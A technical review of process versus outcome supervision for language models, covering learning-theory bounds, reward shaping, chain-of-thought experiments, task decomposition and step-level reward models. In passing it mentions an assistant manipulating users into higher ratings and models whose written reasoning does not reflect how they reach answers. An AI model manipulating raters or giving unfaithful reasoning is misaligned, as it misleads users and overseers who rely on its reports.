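Two methods that are equivalent "up to polynomial factors" can still need very different amounts of data. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out the factor exactly, apart from logarithms. With good coverage and a target error of $\varepsilon$ in the total reward, outcome supervision on a task of $H$ steps needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, while process supervision needs $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Outcome supervision therefore needs roughly 20 times as many attempts on a 20-step task and 1,000 times as many on a 1,000-step task. They proved that no algorithm can avoid this extra factor of $H$, even on a simple chain with two options per step where each option leads to a fixed next state.

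At these rates, process supervision and outcome supervision both need about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ labels, because outcome supervision needs $H$ times as many attempts but uses one label per attempt instead of $H$. Where a program can check answers and attempts take little time or compute, outcome supervision may well use fewer resources overall despite needing more attempts. The number of attempts matters more where each one is a week-long engineering project.

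These results assume that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, so a solution with 19 good steps out of 20 earns most of it. Many tasks aren't scored this way. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, and prove that learning from outcomes may then take on the order of $2^H$ attempts, even with good coverage.

A lock with 20 two-way switches that opens only when all are right shows why. Their bound implies that a learner given random attempts labelled only "opened" or "didn't open" needs at least 262,144 of them to guarantee an average shortfall below one eighth. If someone marks every switch as right or wrong, a single attempt is enough. Labels that stop at the first mistake, like those Uesato and colleagues collected, fall in between. With a fixed set of random attempts, these labels help little with the last switch, because few attempts get the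 first 19 right. But a learner that can try again after each label can correct one switch at a time and open the lock within 21 attempts.

A mathematical derivation resembles the lock because one wrong step usually spoils the answer. But a trained language model doesn't guess at random, and it often gets enough complete solutions right to learn from outcomes. The need for an exponential number of attempts is therefore most relevant to problems far beyond what the model can already do.

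Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that choose which attempts to make. Their guarantee depends on coverability, the coverage that the best possible dataset would provide. When coverability is bounded, outcome feedback needs at most about $H$ times as many attempts as a standard algorithm with step feedback. But they also show that missing step labels can matter even in short tasks. They construct two-step tasks, with rewards that depend on $d$ features, for which step feedback needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts and outcome feedback needs exponentially many in $d$.

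The method of Jia and colleagues also fails when the learner explores. A learner that first fits step rewards and then explores according to them may never collect the data needed to correct the fit. Chen and colleagues avoid this by estimating the rewards and the long-term values together. Their general algorithm is impractical because each round requires solving a difficult optimisation problem. They also give a simpler one for tasks where each action has a fixed result, such as a model adding a line to its own text.

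These results don't establish how much data an actual training run would need, because developers don't train language models with the algorithms studied. The theorems do show that outcome supervision sometimes, but not always, needs exponentially more data.

### When the tidier step is the worse one

So far, the step rewards have been parts of the true objective. In practice they come from people or reward models, whose scores may rank steps differently from that objective. For example, a model might be choosing between two next steps in a solution. Step A looks tidy and a supervisor gives it 0.9, but the model reaches the right answer from it only 20 per cent of the time. Step B looks odd, as AlphaGo's Move 37 did, and gets 0.6, but the model reaches the right answer from it 70 per cent of the time.

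| | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's score | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of success afterwards | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Change from the baseline of 0.45 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

If the later steps score equally well on both paths, training on the supervisor's scores selects A, even though A's success rate is 50 percentage points lower. This can happen even if the supervisor judged both steps honestly and A contains no error, because A leads to a position from which the model rarely recovers.

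The last row of the table shows the advantage, which is how much a step changes the chance of success. If the model currently picks A and B equally often, its chance of success before choosing is 0.45. Step A lowers that chance by 0.25 and step B raises it by 0.25, so rewarding the advantage selects B. Setlur and colleagues argue for rewarding the advantage instead of the usual practice of judging whether a step is correct or relevant, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the answer.

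Rewarding the chance of success after each step would also select B here, but it can fail over several steps. Suppose the model restates the problem five times after B. Its chance of success stays at 0.70, so it collects a reward of 0.70 five times without making progress. Rewarding the advantage would give each restatement zero. Jia and colleagues prove that, in one task they construct, the policy that maximises the summed chances of success falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward.

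Advantages avoid the problem because they add up to the outcome minus the starting chance of success. If the chance of success goes from 0.45 to 0.70, then 0.60, then 1, the rewards are +0.25, −0.10 and +0.40, which sum to 0.55. If it goes from 0.45 to 0.20 and the attempt then fails, the rewards are −0.25 and −0.20, which sum to −0.45. From the same starting chance, the total for a success is always exactly one point higher than the total for a failure, however the chances moved in between.

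Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step by its advantage under a fixed policy, meaning how much the step changes that policy's chance of success, leads to the same best strategy as the outcome reward, even if that policy is not the model being trained. If a reward model only estimates these advantages, the possible loss in performance grows with the reward model's error, the length of the task and how poorly its training data cover the steps that matter.

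Not all of these rewards help training. Setlur and colleagues show that rewarding steps by the model's own advantages produces the same update as the outcome reward, because standard algorithms already compute those advantages. The advantages are also close to zero if the model nearly always fails. A very strong policy's advantages are uninformative too, because it succeeds from almost any step. A policy of intermediate strength can separate the steps better. For example, if a model succeeds 1 per cent of the time from one step and 3 per cent from another, giving it four tries and a perfect check on the answers raises those chances to about 4 and 11 per cent. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to about 7.5. With 1,000 tries, both chances are almost 100 per cent and the gap disappears.

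These step rewards are derived from outcomes, so they still require a policy that sometimes succeeds. If no available policy can solve a problem, every advantage is zero. A person who recognises a promising step can supply information that outcomes can't on such a problem, but step rewards based on that person's judgment aren't guaranteed to lead to the best strategy.

### Rewards that cancel

Advantages are a special case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. A designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to each state $s$. Each step then earns its ordinary reward $r_t$ plus the change in potential:

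$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The discount $\gamma$ has to be the same one that the training algorithm applies to later rewards. Over three steps with $\gamma = 1$, the added terms are

$$[\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + [\Phi(s_4) - \Phi(s_3)] = \Phi(s_4) - \Phi(s_1).$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens with any discount and any number of steps:

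$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1}\tilde r_t = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} r_t + \gamma^{H}\Phi(s_{H+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

If the designer sets the final potential to zero, the total reward differs from the original only by $\Phi(s_1)$. This number depends only on the problem as given, so the model can't influence it. Every strategy's total shifts by the same amount, and the best strategy stays the best. If the potential is the chance of success, the reward for each step equals its advantage.

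The potential can also be something irrelevant to success, such as tidiness. Let $\Phi$ be the supervisor's tidiness score after step A or B, and zero at the beginning and the end. Step A earns 0.9 immediately, but the model loses that 0.9 when it finishes, so A's expected total is 0.20, its chance of success. Step B earns 0.6 and loses it in the same way, so its expected total is 0.70. If the designer forgot to set the final potential to zero, the model could keep the points for tidiness, and A's total of 1.10 would be closer to B's 1.30. If those points also counted double, A would score higher than B, by 2.00 to 1.90.

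Shaping can make learning faster or slower because it changes when rewards arrive. One-step approval can't use shaping this way, because with $\gamma$ at zero no later step can offset an early reward. The supervisor's approval therefore determines what the system learns to do.

### How much approval is free

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give a condition that covers every kind of step reward. After any history $h$ of actions and observations, let $\mathcal A_{\text{process}}(h)$ be the actions that maximise the total step reward from there on, and $\mathcal A_{\text{outcome}}(h)$ the actions that maximise the final result. Every strategy that is best for the step rewards is also best for the outcome if and only if

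$$\mathcal A_{\text{process}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal A_{\text{outcome}}(h) \quad \text{for every history } h.$$

The condition concerns totals, so a misleading score on one step does no harm if later scores offset it. Wu and colleagues also show that the condition holds if the total step rewards always differ from the outcome values by less than half the gap between the best action and the next best. In the example the gap is 0.50, so the condition holds if all errors are below 0.25. Shaping can fail this requirement and still satisfy the condition, because it can change all the values by a large amount without changing their order.

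The researchers checked the condition by training small networks to identify a hidden target. Before answering, the networks could get noisy clues from several tools, with a penalty for each clue. Networks trained on outcomes made decisions closest to those of the optimal planner, while networks rewarded at each step only for immediate progress were closest to a rule that looks one query ahead. Shaped rewards preserved the planner-like behaviour. As the researchers raised the discount factor, which passes more credit back from later steps, the networks switched from the short-sighted pattern to the planner's between 0.5 and 0.7, and violations of the condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95. The tasks were small, and the hand-written scoring rule did not account for later steps. A human supervisor who could forecast the value of a clue might satisfy the condition even with no credit passed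 back.

The condition allows a step reward to favour one of several equally successful steps. If two methods both work 70 per cent of the time, people can reward the one they find easier to follow at no cost in success. They can also reward approval a little when the methods differ. Suppose the total is the chance of success plus $w$ times the supervisor's score. Step B wins as long as

$$0.70 + 0.6w > 0.20 + 0.9w,$$

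which means that $w$ has to be below about 1.67. But on a problem so hard that A succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and B twice, the limit falls to about 0.003. The same small preference for tidy steps may therefore be harmless on easy problems and decisive on hard ones.

In principle, adding exact advantages or potential-based rewards at any positive weight leaves the best strategy unchanged and so doesn't lower the measured score, though computing them takes resources. Advantages measure progress towards the result, and shaping cancels whatever else the potential contains. Rewarding human approval has the same guarantee only while the most successful steps still rank highest. A reward with that guarantee also can't make a system give up a successful method that people object to. To rule out such a method, as with the assistant that manipulates its users into higher ratings, supervisors need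 a step reward that changes which strategy is best, and the measured score will fall.

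## Experiments without training: written reasoning and divided tasks

A model has to produce steps before anyone can reward them, and producing steps could itself make the model better or worse. Researchers can measure this effect without rewarding steps by giving a trained model the same problems with and without written reasoning, or by dividing each problem among several calls to the model. Explicit steps often raised accuracy in these experiments, sometimes by a lot. But none of the experiments rewarded a model for its steps, so they don't show how supervising those steps affects capability.

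### Adding worked steps to a prompt

A language model can pick up a task from a few solved examples in its input, a technique called few-shot prompting. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changed only the examples, by including the reasoning behind each answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11. The new version first shows that the cans hold six balls and that five plus six is 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys six more. A model answered 27 after the ordinary examples and 9, which is correct, after the ones with reasoning.

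The researchers wrote eight worked examples and used them on several sets of arithmetic problems. The hardest set for the models was GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that take several steps. The table shows the percentage of problems that three sizes of Google's PaLM model solved on GSM8K and on a set of one-operation problems. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

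| PaLM parameters | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, worked steps | One-step problems, answer only | One-step problems, worked steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | 41.8 | 46.6 |
| 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | 87.9 | 85.6 |
| 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 |

Writing out reasoning steps more than tripled the largest model's score on GSM8K but slightly lowered the smallest model's. Small models tended to write fluent but illogical reasoning. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method began to help only at around 100 billion parameters, but this applied to models that nobody had trained to reason. Developers now train models with fewer than two billion parameters to reason before they answer.

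LaMDA, another Google model, solved 6.5 per cent of GSM8K problems with ordinary examples and 14.3 per cent with examples that showed worked reasoning. Three control experiments help to explain the gain. LaMDA solved 5.4 per cent when the examples prompted it to write only an equation before the answer. It solved 6.4 per cent when it wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, so extra tokens alone did not help. When the reasoning came after the answer, it solved 6.1 per cent. The gain therefore depended on the model writing meaningful steps before it answered.

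The details of the steps mattered as well. LaMDA scored between 14.3 and 17.6 per cent on GSM8K with worked examples by three different people, and 11.1 per cent with a deliberately terse set. In another trial, two of the researchers could not write examples that taught a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote some that worked perfectly. A supervisor who prescribes a process may face the same difficulty, because two sensible-looking procedures can give very different results.

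The researchers also read 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K solutions and found at most two with wrong reasoning. In one, 36 penguins are sunbathing, then a third go swimming and another third go inside to eat. The model worked out that each group has 12 penguins, then gave 12 as the number still sunbathing without doing the subtraction. The low rate of flawed reasoning is encouraging, since nobody had supervised the steps, but LaMDA solved only the easiest seventh of the problems. Wei and colleagues also warn that flawed reasoning is much more likely to reach the right answer when a question offers a few choices.

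Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got similar gains without any examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to extract the answer. This raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K.

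Their results on common-sense questions were much weaker. Reasoning lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent. On StrategyQA, its effect depended on how the researchers asked for the final answer. With one phrase, accuracy rose from 12.7 per cent without reasoning to 54.8 with it. With another, it fell from 54.3 to 52.3. Nearly all of the gain with the first phrase arose because that phrase lowered the accuracy of direct answers.

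### Why writing adds computation

Theorists attribute the gains in arithmetic to the extra sequential steps that written reasoning allows. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a fixed number of layers. Much of the work within a layer happens in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another before the model produces its next token. Each token the model writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers, so writing down an intermediate result lets the next calculation start from it.

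Suppose a model has to find the final order of five cups after a long list of swaps. If it writes down the order after each swap, it only has to make one small update at a time. To answer immediately, it has to combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers, which no model can do reliably for long enough lists if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the benefit depends on the number of written steps. Let $n$ be the length of the input, $t(n)$ the number of steps, and $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ the problems that some transformer can solve with that many steps. Then

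$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2 + n^2\big).$$

$\mathsf{TIME}$ stands for the problems that a simple computer can solve in the given number of operations, and the tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The left side means that a transformer with $t$ written steps can solve any problem the simple computer can solve in $t$ operations, and the right side means that it can't do vastly more.

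A transformer that writes no intermediate steps can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length, they add little, since a 1,000-token input would allow only about ten. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the shuffling of the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

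*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for transformers that store numbers with very little precision. With $T$ written steps, they can solve any problem that a logic circuit of size $T$ can solve. In the paper's experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on serial tasks, including problems like the cups and repeated squaring, with the largest gains in networks with few layers.

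These proofs show that suitable network weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also don't require steps that a person can read, because the tokens only have to carry the intermediate result forward, which a row of identical dots can't do. Asking for written steps therefore adds to what a transformer can compute, but limiting the number or kind of steps could reduce that gain, unless the model can pass intermediate results forward without text.

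### Where steps add little

If written steps help mainly by adding serial computation, they should help most on tasks that need a lot of it. The evidence broadly supports this. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. Written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. Across all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8 per cent with reasoning and 56.1 per cent without it.

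The researchers then ran their own tests on 20 datasets and 14 models and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, up to 95 per cent of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. The researchers call a problem symbolic if it fits naturally into an agreed formal system, as twelve times four does. Working out where on a river someone could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day takes some thought but is not symbolic in this sense.

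Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. A model can, for example, turn a word problem into equations and then either solve them itself or hand them to a program. Written reasoning helped mainly with carrying out the plan, but the program did that better. The small average gain outside mathematics and logic may also overstate the benefit of written reasoning, which uses more computing than a direct answer. Spending the same computing on several direct answers and combining them would be a fairer comparison.

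This pattern limits what we can conclude about process supervision from the successes. Written steps help most with calculation and logic, where people and programs can check them most easily. Ought's main examples, such as public policy and forecasts of the distant future, look more like the tasks on which steps hardly changed accuracy. But the near-zero difference on those tasks also means that asking for written reasoning did little to lower accuracy on average.

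### When models reason too much

All these experiments relied on prompts. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length by default. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes how these models' accuracy first rises and then falls as their reasoning gets longer. On trivial problems, reasoning models may write tens or even hundreds of times as much as other models for a marginal gain.

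One reason could be that each step makes the next one easier but also brings another chance of a slip. Suppose the expected number of errors in a solution with $L$ steps is

$$\frac{1.6}{L} + 0.004L.$$

The first term represents errors from trying to do too much at once, and the second represents small slips in each step. If errors occur independently, the model succeeds about 71 per cent of the time with five steps, 85 per cent with 20 and 66 per cent with 100. If a better model made only a quarter as many errors of the first kind, it would do best with ten steps, succeeding 92 per cent of the time.

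Research reviewed in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length of reasoning because errors accumulated, and that the best length got shorter as models improved. The paper itself attributes the errors to the network's limited capacity for attention, the mechanism that looks up earlier tokens, rather than to the difficulty of the individual steps. Under either explanation, a supervisor who rewards thoroughness for its own sake could lower accuracy, even if every additional step looks reasonable.

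Extended thinking can also make answers worse on some tasks. *BrainBench* (2026) tests common sense with several kinds of trick question. Extended thinking helped models on questions about social intentions, where the literal reading is often wrong. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and ambiguous wording, where models sometimes changed a correct first answer to a wrong one.

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), restricting how models reasoned improved their performance on tasks about what other people know or believe. The models failed more often when they reasoned longer. Harder questions could have caused both the length and the failures, but limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, so the length was probably part of the cause. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for ways to justify them. Making them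 reason first and then match their conclusion to an option countered this.

Reasoning can also replace useful actions. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an AI agent that hands work to other programs. With thinking switched on, the agent sometimes got a calculation wrong by doing it in its reasoning, although it had succeeded by running code with thinking off. In another case, it concluded that it couldn't access an online document and never tried to open it. These individual failures don't show how often thinking hurts performance.

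Even when reasoning improves results, the improvement may not happen in the visible steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates how much each written step changes a model's chance of success, which is the advantage from the mathematical results above. With thinking, 61 per cent of responses had a high chance of success from the first step onwards, compared with 24 per cent without it. Nearly all of the increase came from responses that would otherwise never have had a high chance, and hardly any from responses that recovered halfway. The later steps may still matter when the chance is high at the first step, because the estimate takes them into account.

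The same paper tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 100 moral questions. When the prompt contained a hint about the answer, most of the model's written steps made no real difference to its chance of success, so grading them would have meant grading text with little influence on the answer.

### Dividing a question among several calls

Ought proposed building systems from separate parts, which goes further than asking one model to write out its reasoning. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues tried this on Ought's research assistant, Elicit, in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023). They started with a simple division of a task, compared the results with known answers, looked for the part that had failed, and repaired it or split it further, then repeated the process.

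One task was to read a report of a medical trial and say whether the trial used a placebo and what it was. The original program asked a language model about the paragraph that looked most relevant, but often picked the wrong one. The improved program asked about every paragraph and combined the answers. Accuracy on whether there was a placebo rose from 71 to 98 per cent on 48 test cases. A related change to how the program gathered evidence raised accuracy in identifying the placebo from 25 to 65 per cent (from five to 13 of 20 cases).

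The improved program also had a branch that imitated the researchers' own approach to the question by listing the groups in the trial and checking whether any had received a placebo. This branch contributed almost nothing, because whenever it found a likely placebo group, it also found that the participants might have known which group they were in, so it gave no clear answer. The researchers could see this because the program recorded every intermediate answer. A simple search for words like "placebo" and "open-label" did nearly as well on the first question, with 94 per cent, but scored only 10 per cent on the second.

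The approach also worked on harder questions. It raised accuracy at describing how well participants had kept to their treatment from 53 to 70 per cent, and accuracy on questions about language-processing papers from 38 to 69 per cent. But extra steps did not always help. On the treatment question, better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy to 61 per cent, and then pruning that selection lowered it to 54. The rise to 70 came from adding examples that experts had answered.

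These results show that a finer division can beat a coarse one, but not that divided systems beat end-to-end training, because the original program was itself a divided system and a fairly weak one. The nearest comparison to end-to-end training put as much of the paper as possible into a single prompt and scored 69 and 30 per cent on the two placebo questions. The developers also had the correct answers throughout and used them to decide what to repair, so information about outcomes guided their supervision of the steps.

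Reppert and colleagues did not expect the advantage to last. They thought process supervision was ahead in early 2023 because language models were still too weak to do complex tasks in one go. They predicted that without better tools for building divided systems, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

### The price of isolation

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measured what is lost when a model answers each part of a question without the other parts in its context. An Anthropic model answered 1,200 questions in three ways: by writing ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, by writing a list of subquestions and answers in one continuous text, and by answering each subquestion in a separate call.

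For example, one question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In the isolated version, one call returns 1996 for The Shins, another returns 2004 for Paramore, and a final call receives both dates and the original question. The first two calls do not include the original question.

The researchers tested how faithful the written reasoning was, meaning how well it reflected the way the model reached its answer. In one test they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer rarely changed, the model was probably not relying on that reasoning. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer, and the researchers measured how far accuracy fell.

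| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Writing the reasoning as subquestions lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance, since each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about one point. Isolating the subquestions lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought, which is probably a real loss. It raised the final-answer error by almost a third, from 14.0 to 18.2 per cent. Accuracy was still higher than the 79.7 per cent the model got from solved examples without any reasoning, so the isolated version kept about a third of the benefit of chain of thought.

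Some of the loss came from badly written subquestions. The model sometimes wrote one that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and then repeated it. Better training could fix this, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues say they don't know how training would change the trade-off.

Separate calls lowered accuracy, but they made the answers depend more on the visible reasoning. A user's wrong suggestion also reduced accuracy by less than half as much as it did with chain of thought. When the user made such a suggestion, separate calls were more accurate, at about 73 per cent compared with 65 per cent for chain of thought. The evidence comes from one model and four sets of multiple-choice questions, so the loss of 4.2 points is a useful example and not a general estimate.

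### Errors over a million steps

Small error rates compound when a single error ruins the result. If each of $s$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^s$, which is 37 per cent for 100 steps at 99 per cent each. To have a 95 per cent chance of finishing a million steps, a system would need an error rate of no more than about one in 20 million steps.

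This calculation is too pessimistic for tasks where mistakes can be repaired. If a system makes an error in one step out of 100 but fixes nine out of ten of its errors, it completes 100 steps correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 steps, its success rate falls back to 37 per cent.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with the problem by voting on every step. They tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading language models that tried to write out the whole solution became unreliable beyond five or six disks.

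The new system used a separate call for each move. Each call received only the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and it returned the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the system kept sampling answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of any other.

Suppose there is only one wrong answer to compete with the right one. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead has a mirror image in which every vote is reversed and the wrong answer wins. The two sequences differ by exactly $k$ votes, so the first is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second. The right answer therefore wins with probability

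$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

If a single answer is right 99 per cent of the time, the odds in its favour are 99 to 1. With a lead of three votes, the odds are $99^3$ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. The table shows the resulting chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

| Lead needed to win a vote | Each answer 99% reliable | Each answer 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically zero | practically zero |
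| 2 votes | practically zero | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task 1,000 times as long needs one or two more votes per step at these levels of reliability. Voting works much less well on large pieces of a task, because two attempts at 1,000 moves rarely agree on every move. At 99 per cent reliability per move, the formula of Meyerson and colleagues implies that getting usable votes on blocks of 1,000 moves takes about 23,000 times as much computation per move as voting on single moves. High accuracy is therefore practical here only with small steps.

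Meyerson and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively cheap OpenAI model without special training in reasoning, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. The system solved the puzzle without error. Voting takes roughly three times as much computing as generating one answer per move, which would be a tax of 200 per cent on Leike's measure. But the researchers calculated that more expensive reasoning models would have cost more in total, even if they had got every move right with a single answer.

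Voting depends on errors being fairly independent. If the same wrong answer comes up 60 per cent of the time, a three-vote lead reduces the chance of getting the step right from 40 to 23 per cent. Some moves were unusually error-prone, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced this problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Around 10 per cent of answers over about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1 per cent of shorter ones.

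The result is evidence that many small, understandable steps can add up to a long and exact piece of work. It is much weaker evidence against Byrnes's doubts about hard problems, because the researchers supplied a strategy that solves the puzzle and knew in advance what counted as a step. Finding a good strategy, or a good way to divide an unfamiliar task, is what Ought called the fundamental problem. Meyerson and colleagues made a start on this problem with a system that splits multiplications of large numbers into simpler ones and votes on how to split them, and they describe the first results as promising.

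Voting also replaces the supervisor with agreement among samples from the same model. Agreement was enough for the puzzle because the model was nearly always right about a single move. But it would not reveal a mistake the model makes consistently, and it does not show whether a person would approve of the step.

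## Comparisons of reward models that judge steps or answers

A reward model can catch mistakes that voting misses, because it learns from labels that mark work as right or wrong. Comparing a reward model that judges steps (a PRM) with one that judges answers (an ORM) tests whether learning to judge steps makes a model worse at picking right answers. In most comparisons the PRM does at least as well, but its lead depends heavily on the problems and on who or what labelled the steps.

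### Similar answers, different working

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first broad comparison. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K in several ways. The most process-based version learned to imitate worked solutions that people had written. The most outcome-based version started with only five worked examples. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and learned to imitate only those that reached the right answer, repeating this for up to five rounds.

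At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer. The model trained to imitate people's worked solutions got 22.3 per cent of the problems wrong, and the one trained on final answers got 23.5 per cent wrong, a difference of about 16 problems out of 1,319. Outcome supervision was the better choice for anyone who cared only about final answers, because it reached similar accuracy with much shorter labels.

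But trace error, which measures mistakes in the working, was 11.4 per cent for the model that imitated people and 19.8 per cent for the one trained on answers. The outcome-trained model wrote the face-mask solution that counted two days in a day. In another of its solutions, about a leaking boat, the working ends with 1.6 litres of water on board, but the final answer is given correctly as 16.

These trace errors are rough estimates. People checked 200 correctly answered problems per model, and two raters agreed on whether a whole solution was sound 87 per cent of the time. But most solutions were sound, so the raters would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. If a solution counts as faulty only when both raters object, the trace error is 7.9 per cent for the outcome-trained model and 4.8 per cent for the other.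 If one objection is enough, the figures are 31.7 and 18.0 per cent. The outcome-trained model does worse under either rule, but the size of the gap is uncertain. In one published example, an annotator marked a blank line before the answer as an error, though the researchers would have accepted it.

### An answer checker that checks steps

Adding a reward model reduced both kinds of error. The reward model scored all 96 solutions, and the system chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score. The table shows the error rates as percentages.

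| Training | Choice of answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating people | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| On answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating people | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating people | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with ORM | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitating people, then reinforcement learning with ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
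| Imitating people, then reinforcement learning with PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The ORM cut the imitating model's trace error from 11.4 to 4.4 per cent, although its labels did not show which steps were wrong. After each step, the ORM predicts whether the final answer will be right, but its predictions matched the human step labels more often (85 per cent of the time) than the answer labels (77 per cent), which probably explains the improvement. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a faulty step is easier for the network than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

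The table's comparison of the ORM and the PRM is therefore less clean than it looks. Both ended up checking steps. The researchers also had only 9,856 step labels, so they made the PRM by training the finished ORM a little further. The improvement from 14.8 to 14.1 per cent measures the effect of adding a few step labels to an ORM.

The last three rows of the table add reinforcement learning. In each round with the ORM, the model imitated the highest-scoring of its 96 solutions. With the PRM, it imitated a solution built one step at a time from the best of 96 candidates for each step. After the same initial training to imitate people, the two methods differed by about three test problems, so rewarding steps didn't visibly make final answers less accurate. But this was a mild form of reinforcement learning. The researchers also picked the best of the five rounds by its error on the test problems,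 which makes the reinforcement-learning results look slightly better than they would on new problems.

Correct reasoning steps also had a practical benefit. Letting a system decline the 30 per cent of questions on which its reward model is least confident reduces its error on the rest. For the model that imitated people, the error fell about fivefold with the PRM, from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent, but for the outcome-trained model it fell only threefold. One possible reason is that a reward model's confidence is more reliable when correct answers usually come with correct steps.

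### 800,000 labelled steps

A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran a larger comparison. They used GPT-4, harder problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and about 80 times as many step labels. One fixed version of GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. Labellers could see the correct final answer but no reference solution. They marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one.

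Labelers mostly saw solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model (PRM), because each contained at least one mistake that the PRM had missed. In smaller experiments, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random. OpenAI released the labels as a dataset called PRM800K. The outcome reward model (ORM) learned from about ten times as many solutions, and a program checked their answers.

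The researchers then sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and had each reward model pick one per problem. The PRM's choice was correct on 78.2 per cent of the problems, the ORM's on 72.4 per cent, and the most common answer on 69.6 per cent. The PRM made about a fifth fewer errors than the ORM, and its lead widened as the number of samples grew.

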